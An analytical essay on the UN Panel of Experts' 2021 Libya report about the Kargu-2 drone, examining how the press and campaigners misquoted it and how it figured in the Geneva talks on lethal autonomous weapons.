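# The UN Libya report on the Kargu-2 drone in the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons

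## What the UN panel wrote and how it was reported, March to June 2021

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, investigators working for the UN Security Council named it as an example of a "lethal autonomous weapons system" in one paragraph of a 548-page report on Libya. They wrote that such weapons had taken part in attacks on retreating forces a year earlier. The investigators had not established that any of these weapons had picked out people and attacked them on its own, but journalists found the paragraph in late May, and within days many of their readers had read that a machine had done so for the first time. The episode nevertheless became part of the debate over whether governments should ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which diplomats were still having in Geneva in November 2026.

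Those diplomats use the name LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems, and in 2021 they had no agreed definition of it. The Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Governments discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all member states, prepares recommendations. The members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the wider international debate over regulating or banning such weapons was more than a decade old by 2021, and most of it had rested on the assumption that they did not yet exist.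 A confirmed attack would have disproved that assumption.

### The war, the Panel and the drone

On 4 April 2019 armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey backed the government, and Haftar's backers included Russia and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of the year the fighting had reached a stalemate, in which Haftar's forces held the approaches to the capital and controlled most of the airspace. Turkey and the Tripoli government signed a military agreement on 27 November 2019, and Turkey then sent frigates, air-defence batteries and advisers. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. The government's forces retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

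Paragraphs 60 to 65 of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) cover this campaign. The Panel's members are independent investigators who report to the Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions, and they do not speak for the UN as a whole. In these paragraphs they were concerned with the arms embargo rather than autonomous weapons, and they wanted to show that illegal deliveries had changed the course of the war. They list the Kargu-2 among many items of Turkish equipment, including howitzers, rocket launchers and jamming gear. The Panel wrote that it had relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the "highest achievable standard of proof", though the pandemic had restricted its travel. Its members reached Libya in late November 2020, about eight months after the offensive began.

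The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision, using onboard software that sorts the objects in the camera's picture into types. STM advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that worked against fixed or moving targets, and gave vehicles and persons as examples. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, emphasized the use against persons in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021). By his account, STM designed the Kargu-2 for use against people, unlike the larger Bayraktar TB2 drones that Turkey also supplied.

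### Paragraphs 63 and 64, clause by clause

Paragraph 63 starts with Serraj's announcement and then describes the Turkish equipment that supported the offensive. In the sentence that made the news, the Panel wrote that logistics convoys and retreating Haftar forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It named the weapons as "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems, and added "other loitering munitions".

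Because the sentence joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", it would be strictly true even if unmanned combat aerial vehicles had carried out every attack. These are armed drones, such as the TB2, that a crew flies from the ground. The Panel listed both convoys, which are lines of vehicles, and retreating forces, which are people, as targets, but did not say which weapon attacked which. The words "other loitering munitions" put the Kargu-2 in an existing and fairly ordinary class of arms. The Panel used the same term elsewhere. Its table of embargo breaches lists an "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", identified on 27 May 2020, with Turkey responsible, and annex 30, which paragraph 63 cites, is an infographic with "loitering munition" in its title. The Panel included these infographics as evidence that weapons had been delivered in violation of the embargo, not to document how they were used.

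Later arguments rely mostly on the next sentence. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This describes how the weapons were set up. A drone that does not require a data link may still have one, and its operator may be using it. The sentence also does not specify whether a person had picked the target before launch. The Panel gave no date, place or outcome for any single strike by a Kargu-2.

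In paragraph 64, the Panel goes a little further, writing that Haftar's units, once in retreat, suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Panel used "and" here, so it evidently believed that both kinds of weapon took part in the pursuit. This is fair support for the view that Kargu-2s, or something like them, flew against retreating troops, but it doesn't establish which mode they flew in.

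The same paragraph contains the only mention of losses. The Panel wrote that the two kinds of drone were a highly effective combination against the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system that the Emirates had delivered to Haftar. It added that "these suffered significant casualties" even when used "in a passive electro-optical role", which means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar switched off. "These" must refer to the Pantsirs, because only an air-defence system can be used like that. The Panel reported no human deaths from autonomous weapons in either paragraph.

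A footnote to the heading of the whole passage lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the sentence about programming. A separate footnote, reading only "Confidential source", belongs to the last sentence of paragraph 63, on Turkish jamming of Haftar's drones. Steve Trimble of *Aviation Week* wrote in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that the Kargu-2 attack rested on a single confidential source, but he seems to have attached this footnote to the wrong claim.

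### How "may have" got lost

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but hardly anyone remarked on the drone for more than two months. In late May, David Hambling in *New Scientist* and Zachary Kallenborn in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* brought it to public notice. Kallenborn, who studied drone warfare and terrorism at the University of Maryland, worded his article cautiously. Its title was *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, with the answer "Quite possibly", and he wrote in the opening line that the Kargu-2 "may have" hunted people down. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", he wrote, it would likely be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon being used to kill.

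On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating without qualification that a drone able to select and engage targets by itself had attacked soldiers in Libya, and put "if confirmed" in the next line. National Public Radio (NPR) ran a story on 1 June, republished by KPBS as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, which said that an autonomous weapon had made its "wartime debut" but correctly noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. The same day, a *Business Insider* headline was circulating on Twitter that read "A rogue killer drone 'hunted down' a human target without being instructed to", which The EurAsian Times reproduced. Paragraph 63 does not support the word "rogue", since the Panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack.

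The technology site CNET made a different mistake by cutting words from the Panel's sentence. Its story, as quoted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, has the retreating forces "remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The quotation omits the human-operated drones and the "or", which removes the paragraph's most important ambiguity, namely which kind of weapon was used. Anyone who read only this version would reasonably have concluded that the Panel had attributed the attacks to autonomous weapons.

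The *New York Times* covered the report more carefully on 3 June. Its article, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), kept "may have" in the headline and first sentence, and noted that the Panel had not reported any casualties. The reporter also asked the UN, which declined to comment on a report written by independent experts. The full headline ended with "U.N. Says", a phrase NPR and others also used, even though the UN had declined to comment.

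On the same day, The Verge published James Vincent's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, the most sceptical of the early accounts. Vincent credited *New Scientist* with a careful headline and complained that later reports had "lost this nuance". He noted that the Panel had not said outright that unsupervised machines had killed people. But he also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks, mistakenly applying to the men what the Panel had written about the Pantsirs. The error has persisted because Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of a Red Cross teaching casebook, reprints the article. It appears there directly after the Panel's paragraphs, so an attentive student can notice the difference.

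Headlines continued to omit the doubt expressed in the articles. Trimble's article had "may have attacked" in its first sentence but "attacked" in its title. On 4 June, Fox 5 NY's *Fully autonomous drone was used to 'hunt down' soldiers, UN says* (2021) followed the same pattern and dated the attack to 27 March 2020. The Panel gave that as the day Serraj announced the offensive, and said the attacks came "subsequently". Late March also looks early for the attacks because, according to Crino and Dreby's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey's Fighting in Libya* (2020), Turkish drone activity in Libya almost stopped in March, while Turkey was fighting in Syria. It resumed at full force in April, when both Libyan sides used loitering munitions. By 7 July, at least one major newspaper was reporting the attack as fact. In *The U.S. says humans will always be in control of AI weapons*, De Vynck (2021) wrote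 in the *Washington Post* that dozens of small drones had decided for themselves what looked like a target and dived on trucks and soldiers, and called this "a real scene that played out last spring". The Panel gave no number of drones and described no such scene.

Some writers were more cautious. Al-Monitor (2021) wrote that the drones "might have been used" to kill and that the Panel had not specified any deaths, and Nasu wrote of a "possible use".

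### What the specialists disagreed about

Kallenborn and Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed on more than the coverage suggested. Both thought the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously, and neither claimed that the Panel had said outright that it had done so. They differed over how far to trust the Panel's implication that it had. Kallenborn told the *Times* that the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone chose a target itself and harmed someone. McDonald told The Verge that the drone could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

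Kallenborn's reading of the text is natural. When investigators describing a pursuit mention that a weapon was programmed to work without a data link, they probably mean that it worked that way in the pursuit. But the Panel did not show how it knew this, so the implication may be unreliable. Kallenborn himself acknowledged the uncertainty in June. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) quotes him as saying that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". On the evidence in the two paragraphs, McDonald's position is safer.

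More investigation might not have helped much. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", Kallenborn told The Verge. A witness on the ground cannot see whether a person or the software chose the target. The UNIDIR commentary, which Defense One (2021) also ran, adds that even taking a weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do, and that a contractor's claims about artificial intelligence are weak evidence. Records from the control station or testimony from the crew might settle the matter, but the Panel cited neither in these paragraphs.

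Even with better records, it would also be difficult to decide whether the Kargu-2s counted as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The UNIDIR commentary argues that they would meet most definitions if they carried out every step of an attack themselves and distinguished between many kinds of target. If they only locked onto an object in the video image and followed it, they would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. The commentary guesses that they fell somewhere in between and concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether their use in Libya crossed the threshold.

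Claims that this was a "first" are weakened by the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. Troops launch it towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours searching for radar signals. It dives onto a transmitter when it detects one, without anyone having to approve the target, and the manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon". The Panel listed a Harpy among the arms delivered to the Tripoli government's side, identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2, and called it a loitering munition without further comment. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the *Times* that such munitions had been in use for some time, that several manufacturers claimed theirs could act autonomously, and that Libya was "not really" a groundbreaking moment.

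Kallenborn replied that a radar seeker and a camera fail differently. A child in the street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. This is a good reply, and it supports a narrower claim about the first use of machine vision to select and kill a person. That claim requires an autonomous strike and a death, and the Panel documented neither. *New Scientist* seems not to have considered the matter closed, since in June 2026 it reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier under the title *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

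### The Turkish denials

STM did not answer the *Times*, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later denied the story to Nikkei Asia. According to The EurAsian Times's account of the interview, Güleryüz said that a Kargu-2 attack depends on "a manual operator pressing a button", and that the operator can call it off at any time before the strike. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, and added, "We are not there yet". The company's advertising had claimed more, offering the drone with an autonomous mode as well as a manual one. Telling humans from vehicles is also a large part of selecting targets autonomously.

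İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the UN report. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engage a target they have not identified with complete certainty, and that a human controls even the flight to the target. But he conceded, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

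Both men had an interest in the answer, one as the seller of the weapon and the other as an official of the state that the Panel accused of breaking the embargo. Their statements are still some evidence, and the Panel published nothing that refutes them. But Demir's assurance covers only the procedures of the Turkish armed forces. The Tripoli government's forces carried out the offensive in paragraph 63, with Turkish advisers alongside, and the Panel did not record who was operating the Kargu-2s.

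## The Stop Killer Robots campaign and the Red Cross, 2019 to 2021

On 26 September 2019, six months before the Libyan offensive, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote to the Turkish foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, to ask how people would control the Kargu. She wrote on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 118 non-governmental organisations in 59 countries. The campaign wanted a treaty banning weapons that work without "meaningful human control", its standard for how far people must decide on and supervise a use of force.

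### The letter to Turkey

Wareham's letter for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *KARGU Autonomous Tactical Multi-Rotor Attack* (2019), took the drone's functions from STM's advertising and from the press. It cited an STM video of April 2018 that advertised an "ability to autonomously Fire-and-Forget through the entry of the target coordinates". STM had also told the newspaper *Hürriyet* that the drone would locate targets with artificial intelligence and facial recognition. An operator who enters coordinates has decided where the drone will strike, and the drone only has to get there, whereas a drone that searches for a face has to find the target itself. The Panel later credited the weapons in Libya with a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" goes beyond what STM had advertised in the video.

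Wareham asked how people would control the Kargu's targeting and attack, whether Turkey would use it in Syria the following year, as *New Scientist* had just reported, and whether Turkey planned to use it elsewhere. She also asked whether Turkey intended to let the Kargu identify, track, select and fire at targets without meaningful human control and, if not, how Turkey would prevent such use. Answers to the last two questions would have helped a great deal in interpreting paragraph 63.

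Turkey told the CCW that lethal autonomous weapons were "an issue which is still hypothetical". For that reason it did not support a ban, although it affirmed the need for human control. Wareham dated the remark to April 2018, the same month as STM's video. Human Rights Watch (2020), a survey of country positions that Wareham also wrote, dated it to April 2016 but cited Turkish statements from both years, so Turkey may well have said it twice. But Wareham also cited an Ipsos poll of 26 countries from December 2018, in which opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest in Turkey, at 78%.

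No reply to the letter appears to be public. The survey, published eleven months later, mentions neither the letter nor a reply and states only that Turkey was developing, producing and using weapons with autonomous functions. Turkey had answered a similar enquiry before. Human Rights Watch wrote in June 2016 about a planned line of armed towers on the Syrian border, and a Turkish diplomat replied in March 2017 that the project would not include any autonomous weapon.

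Wareham also sent a copy to İsmail Demir, addressing him as chairman of STM's executive board. Demir was the procurement chief who denied the UN report in 2021. If he still held the STM post then, he was representing the manufacturer's interests as well as the state's.

### How campaigners quoted paragraph 63

Stop Killer Robots wrote in an undated statement, *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, that a UN report "has revealed" the use of autonomous weapons in Libya. It quoted the Panel as saying that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as the example. The Panel had written "by the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". Like CNET, the campaign cut the human-operated drones and the "or", which turned a list of weapons that might have carried out the attacks into a statement that autonomous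 weapons did so.

The ellipsis shows that words are missing, but it comes before "by" and the missing words came after "by", so a reader would more likely guess that the campaign had left out a date or a place. The campaign also named only fighters as the targets, whereas the Panel had listed logistics convoys first. Press statements normally shorten long sentences, but this cut changed the sentence's meaning.

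The campaign added that this was the first time a UN report had noted the use of autonomous weapons. That is defensible as a description of the Panel's wording, apart from the fact that the Panel does not speak for the UN. The campaign then went further, writing that the technology for weapons that can target people without meaningful human control "is here now and is being used without regulation". It called on states to respond to the report and urgently negotiate prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control and prevent the adoption of machines that would target people. The campaign had wanted a treaty long before the events in Libya, and its case for one did not depend on them.

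Other members of the coalition handled the passage differently. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British group Article 36, quoted both sentences about the drones in full and concluded that technologies urgently needing regulation "are coming into use". This claim is more modest, and would be reasonable even if an operator had directed every Kargu-2 by hand.

Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* attributed the attacks to the Kargu-2 alone and dated the Panel's report a year too early. But it called the drone a loitering munition and said that such munitions let a human operator monitor the attack and intervene. A reader would have taken Libya as an example of growing autonomy, with a person probably still in charge.

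The Dutch peace organisation PAX, another member, used the case in December 2021, while governments were meeting in Geneva for the CCW's Review Conference. Its web article *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* begins with Libya. PAX wrote that soldiers normally control the Kargu remotely, but that according to the UN report the weapons "were programmed to attack targets autonomously". It asked how anyone had retained meaningful human control, raised the possibility of facial recognition against human targets, and called for international rules as soon as possible. "Autonomously" is PAX's paraphrase of the Panel's phrase about data connectivity. The paraphrase is natural, since the Panel did call the weapons autonomous, but it implies that the weapons chose their own targets, which the Panel had left open.

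The article introduced a more careful research report on ten weapons, *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser 2021), written for PAX and the campaign's research arm. It quotes the Panel's words about data connectivity without adding to them. According to Kayser, the Kargu's portable ground station lets the user approve a strike or abort the mission. STM had said that "ethically a human should be involved in the loop", but Kayser replied that the drone might still be technically able to attack by itself. Kayser also gives the Kargu a range of 15 km but a communication range of only 5 to 10 km. This suggests a practical reason for wanting a mode that needs no data link, although it doesn't show that anyone in Libya flew the drone beyond communication range.

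Kayser defined autonomous weapons as systems that detect targets and apply force to them based on sensor inputs, and concluded that the ten systems, including the Kargu, were "not necessarily" autonomous weapons in that sense. Many could be configured to work that way. Kayser expected a series of steps towards more autonomy "rather than a watershed moment". Kayser's view is hard to reconcile with the campaign's earlier announcement that a UN report had revealed autonomous weapons in use, and is closer to what the Panel's evidence supports.

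### The Red Cross position of May 2021

On 12 May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published its own proposal for new rules. The Panel had dated its report 8 March, but most of the press coverage came in late May and June. Human Rights Watch mentioned the Kargu-2 the day after the ICRC's announcement, and Article 36 did so the following week, both slightly before most of the coverage. Stop Killer Robots' timeline, *The story so far*, lists the UN report after the ICRC position, so a reader could easily think the report appeared second.

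Nothing suggests that the Panel's report prompted the ICRC to act. The ICRC did not mention Libya, the Panel or the Kargu-2 in the position, its background paper or *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech by its president, Maurer, that launched the position. Defense One's news story on the speech, *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, does not mention Libya either. Article 36 noted both developments and said they had come together "coincidentally". The ICRC had been urging governments to agree limits since 2015, but had left open whether policy standards or shared practices might be enough. In 2021 it wanted the limits set in legally binding rules.

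Under the ICRC's (2021) definition, an autonomous weapon, once active, strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. According to the background paper, the simplest test is whether a person chooses the specific target. A Kargu-2 that flew off to find a truck or a soldier matching such a profile would be an autonomous weapon, but one whose operator had picked out a particular truck before losing contact would not, even though it completed the attack alone. The Panel's word "find" suggests the first case, but the Panel did not describe how the drones found anything.

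The ICRC recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argued that commanders who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct the weapon at a military target or limit the harm, as international humanitarian law already requires. The ICRC was particularly worried about machine learning, because even the people responsible for a weapon may be unable to tell why the software reacted as it did.

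STM advertised machine learning on the Kargu-2, so the concern clearly applies. Whether the ban would have covered the drone depends on how reliably the drone recognised targets and how well its users understood it, and the Panel reported on neither. The UNIDIR commentary suggested that the drones would have failed "constantly" in surroundings as complex as those in Libya, but it included no record of any failure.

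The second ban the ICRC proposed, on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", is the recommendation most relevant to the Kargu-2. STM gave persons as an example of the targets its software could deal with, so an autonomous mode built for that purpose would fall under the ban even if no one had ever switched it on. If Kargu-2s in Libya picked out fighters and attacked them, the ban would cover that too. It might not cover an attack on the convoys, because the ICRC later explained that it meant force directed at persons as opposed to objects. A drone programmed to hit trucks would probably fall outside the ban even if it killed the drivers.

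The ICRC's legal argument for protecting people in this way fits the scene in paragraphs 63 and 64 quite well. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are not. The ICRC argued that people surrender or react to wounds in too many ways for a target profile to capture, and that a fighter's status may change between the launch and the strike. The Panel wrote that Haftar's units "usually retreated in disarray", and some men in such a retreat are likely to be surrendering. In a teaching case for the Red Cross casebook, Rešlová asks students whether the Kargu-2 had to be able to recognise surrender and injury, but the Panel did not say whether it could.

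The ICRC wanted governments to regulate all other autonomous weapons rather than ban them. It proposed these limits:

- on targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
- on how long, over what area and at what scale the weapon operates
- on the situation, for example to places without civilians
- on the way people and machine work together, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

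The Pantsir air-defence vehicles that the Panel mentioned are military by nature. Trucks in a supply convoy may not be, since civilians drive similar ones, and according to the background paper, identical vehicles may differ in legal status. Kayser gives the Kargu a flight time of 30 minutes, which would limit how long a single drone could search. The Panel did not say how large an area the drones covered or whether civilians were nearby. Its sentence about data connectivity matters most for the supervision requirement, because nobody can call off a drone without a link to it. A Kargu-2 that attacked without a link would have failed this requirement, but one that was only capable of doing so, and attacked with its operator still connected, might have met it.

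### Whether such weapons were already attacking people

The ICRC's account of what armed forces were doing at the time differs sharply from the campaign's. In the background paper, the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use except landmines. It acknowledged loitering weapons with autonomous modes, but only against radars "and possibly vehicles". It listed "hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition", a fair description of the Kargu as STM was promoting it, among the systems that could become autonomous weapons in future. It added that this might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

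The ICRC addressed the GGE on 3 August 2021, when the Libya story had been in the news for two months. The parts of its statement that Rešlová reprints do not discuss the story. The ICRC told governments that autonomous weapons were "highly constrained in their use", and that armed forces mostly used them against certain types of military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close human supervision. Rešlová asks students in her case whether the use of the Kargu-2 fits that description, though the casebook carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the ICRC's opinions.

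The August statement and the campaign's claim can both be true, because "mostly" allows for exceptions such as a few autonomous attacks in Libya. The campaign's sentence about technology that "is here now" is also easier to defend if read strictly, as a claim about what the technology makes possible. A Kargu-2 with software for recognising people, flown in Libya by an operator who approved every strike, would be consistent with both that sentence and the ICRC's statement.

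In its May background paper, the ICRC wrote that autonomous weapons "are not yet used to target humans directly", while the campaign wrote that such weapons had hunted down fighters in Libya. These statements contradict each other if both organisations meant the same thing by an autonomous weapon, but they may have meant different things. The ICRC's test was whether a person chose the specific target, whereas the campaign adopted the Panel's label, which the Panel never explained.

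Each organisation's account also suited its argument. The ICRC presented its proposed ban as "grounded in present practice", and told the GGE in August that its proposals matched what armed forces were already doing. A confirmed attack on people would have weakened that argument, although it would also have made rules seem more urgent. The campaign argued that rules were urgently needed, so a first case of such an attack helped it.

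On the evidence the Panel published, the ICRC's more careful wording, that it knew of no such use, is easier to defend than either flat statement. But the ICRC did not say it had looked into the Libyan attacks, so its paper is weak evidence that no autonomous attack took place there. Neither the ICRC nor the UN had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield by August 2026, when they renewed a joint appeal, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

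## The Geneva talks of 2021

When governments resumed their discussion of autonomous weapons in June 2021, the Libya story was about a month old, but few delegates seem to have used it. They began with an informal online exchange from 28 June to 2 July. Ray Acheson, who reported on the talks for the *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, wrote in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021) that Russia had refused to allow any formal session that was not fully in person. The GGE then met in Geneva in August, in September and October, and in December. It had to agree on recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference of 13–17 December, which had the power to open treaty negotiations.

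### Who mentioned the attack

Campaigners had the most reason to bring up Libya, but did not mention it in their main speech to the June exchange. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) called for a treaty because of the dangers to human dignity, accountability and existing law. Article 36 had quoted the Panel's sentences in May. By Acheson's account, it now urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people "before anyone gets hurt", which suggests that it did not regard Libya as an established case of such harm.

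Sri Lanka's delegate alluded to the episode on 3 August, the first day of the formal sessions. In *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2021), a speech named after the agenda item, she said that governments were already hearing "reports of actual use of autonomous weapons" against people. She named neither Libya nor Turkey, but she very probably meant the Panel's report. She mentioned the reports to show urgency, arguing that technology was overtaking the talks and that only a legally binding instrument based on human control offered any hope.

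Sri Lanka referred to "reports" of such use, which was more cautious than the campaign's claim that the UN had "revealed" it. Sri Lanka's case for a treaty did not depend on the reports. The delegate had argued earlier in the speech that the issue was whether a machine should decide when to fire, not how well it could do so. Later the same day, the ICRC told the meeting that armed forces kept autonomous weapons under tight constraints.

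Sri Lanka did not repeat the remark in its later speeches on the subject. On 27 September, Sri Lanka (2021) again asked for limits "before it is too late" but did not mention reported use. At the Review Conference, it expressed concern about the "potential development and the use" of uncontrollable weapons. No other government is known to have mentioned the episode, though some delegates may have done so in their speeches, many of which survive only as UN audio recordings.

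Turkey had several chances to respond. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists its delegate as speaking twice on 4 August, the day after Sri Lanka's speech, and again in each of the later sessions. It doesn't include the texts of the speeches, so it doesn't show whether he mentioned the Kargu-2. Turkey did not reply in writing. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists no working paper or written contribution from Turkey for 2021, and neither does the fuller list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). The known Turkish denials came from STM and the procurement chief, outside the talks.

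### The argument that such weapons did not yet exist

The Panel's report looked most useful as an answer to one argument against a treaty, which was that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so nobody could know their risks and it made no sense to prohibit them. Acheson (2021), writing in *Disrupting denialism* after the August session, attributed this argument to some governments and said they were nonetheless sure that the weapons would bring real benefits. This is an opponent's summary, and it does not name any particular delegation. But Stop Killer Robots (2019), in its letter to the Turkish foreign minister, had already recorded Turkey's similar view that lethal autonomous weapons systems "do not exist".

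Whether Libya refutes the argument depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Governments had not agreed on a definition in 2021 and were still discussing one in 2026. The campaign favoured a broad description that covered any weapon that processes sensor data to select and engage targets automatically. Armed forces had owned such weapons for decades. Sauer (2021), a long-standing participant in the talks writing for an ICRC blog, cited defences that fire at incoming missiles and shells without human intervention. On this description, the claim that autonomous weapons did not exist was already false before anyone flew a Kargu-2 in Libya.

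France and Germany wanted to separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, and the GGE's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, took up the idea. His paper described fully autonomous weapons as "systems designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, written for Article 36, Moyes (2021) objected that nobody would deliberately build such a system. A soldier who launches a Kargu-2 on orders is acting within a chain of command, even if the drone's software then picks the target. A government using the chair's wording could therefore have accepted everything in paragraph 63 of the UN report and still denied that fully autonomous weapons existed.

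If the question was whether any army already used machine vision to choose people as targets, a confirmed attack in Libya would have proved that one did. But Sauer, writing during the September session, noted that it was still unclear whether someone had piloted the drones remotely or whether they had hurt anyone. The Panel's use of the term LAWS would not have settled much either, since the Panel had not defined it.

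STM's advertising of an autonomous mode was arguably more relevant than the Panel's report, because a weapon can exist before anyone has used it. But Sauer thought governments should stop trying to distinguish LAWS from other weapons, since an army could give almost any weapon the ability to select and attack targets. He wanted governments instead to set rules for what people must decide and when.

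The argument has a worse flaw, which does not depend on any facts about Libya. Its conclusion would not follow even if the weapons did not exist. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out in a briefing paper that governments had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995, through a protocol to the CCW itself. Acheson's complaint about inconsistency is also strong, because a government that cannot know the risks of a future weapon cannot be certain of its benefits either.

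Some supporters of new rules also had a reason not to mention Libya. Acheson (2021), in *Convergence against killer robots*, reported that Palestine, Portugal and Ireland saw a rare chance to prevent harm, whereas disarmament usually responds to harm already done. This argument is more persuasive if the harm has not started. No delegation is known to have given this reason for its silence, and there are simpler explanations, such as reluctance to accuse another member of something the Panel had not shown.

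### Whether the report increased the pressure

Reuters gave the Panel's report more importance than the delegates seem to have given it. As the Review Conference opened, Farge (2021), in *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*, wrote that pressure on the talks had increased "in part due to" the report. Four days later, Reuters' *UN talks on killer robots delayed without deal* (2021) made the slightly weaker claim that the talks had "taken on new urgency since" the report, which concerns timing more than cause. Both articles kept the word "may" but said the Panel had described a possible first autonomous drone attack, although the Panel had not called it a first.

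Neither article gives a source for the claim, and nobody quoted in them mentions Libya. Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots and the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, both warned that technology was moving faster than the talks. Their warnings are consistent with Reuters' view but do not confirm it.

People close to the talks offered other explanations. Acheson (2021), in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, attributed the unusual public interest to growing awareness of artificial intelligence and algorithms. Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International had also gathered more than 17,000 signatures for a treaty. Sauer considered the ICRC's call for binding rules a major milestone and expected the approaching conference to add to the pressure. But he also thought the Libya headlines had made more people aware of how far the technology had come. So Reuters may well have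 been right about public attention, even though the report left little trace in the negotiations.

The campaigners also wrote little about it in their coverage of the talks. The August editorials in the *CCW Report*, two by Acheson and one by Richard Moyes, do not name Libya, nor does Moyes's later analysis of the session. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021) praised Sri Lanka among the Asian countries whose interventions had "propelled our discussion forward", but left out what Sri Lanka had said about reported use.

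The omission is more surprising in the briefing paper that Human Rights Watch published on 1 December to persuade governments to open negotiations on a treaty. The organisation based its case on law, ethics, accountability and security, and argued, like the ICRC, that a machine would struggle to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. The Libyan retreat would have illustrated this well, and Human Rights Watch had discussed the Kargu-2 in May, but the paper mentions neither the drone nor Libya. It also contains the sentence "Human beings have always made use-of-force decisions themselves", which would need qualification if an autonomous Kargu-2 had attacked anyone. Human Rights Watch may have left the case out because it was disputed and the argument did not need it.

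### How the consensus rule decided the outcome

On 13 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged the Review Conference to agree "an ambitious plan for the future" to restrict the use of certain types of autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, the Director-General of the UN's Geneva office delivered the message. In the sentence that Reuters quoted, Guterres did not mention Libya and asked for less than a general ban.

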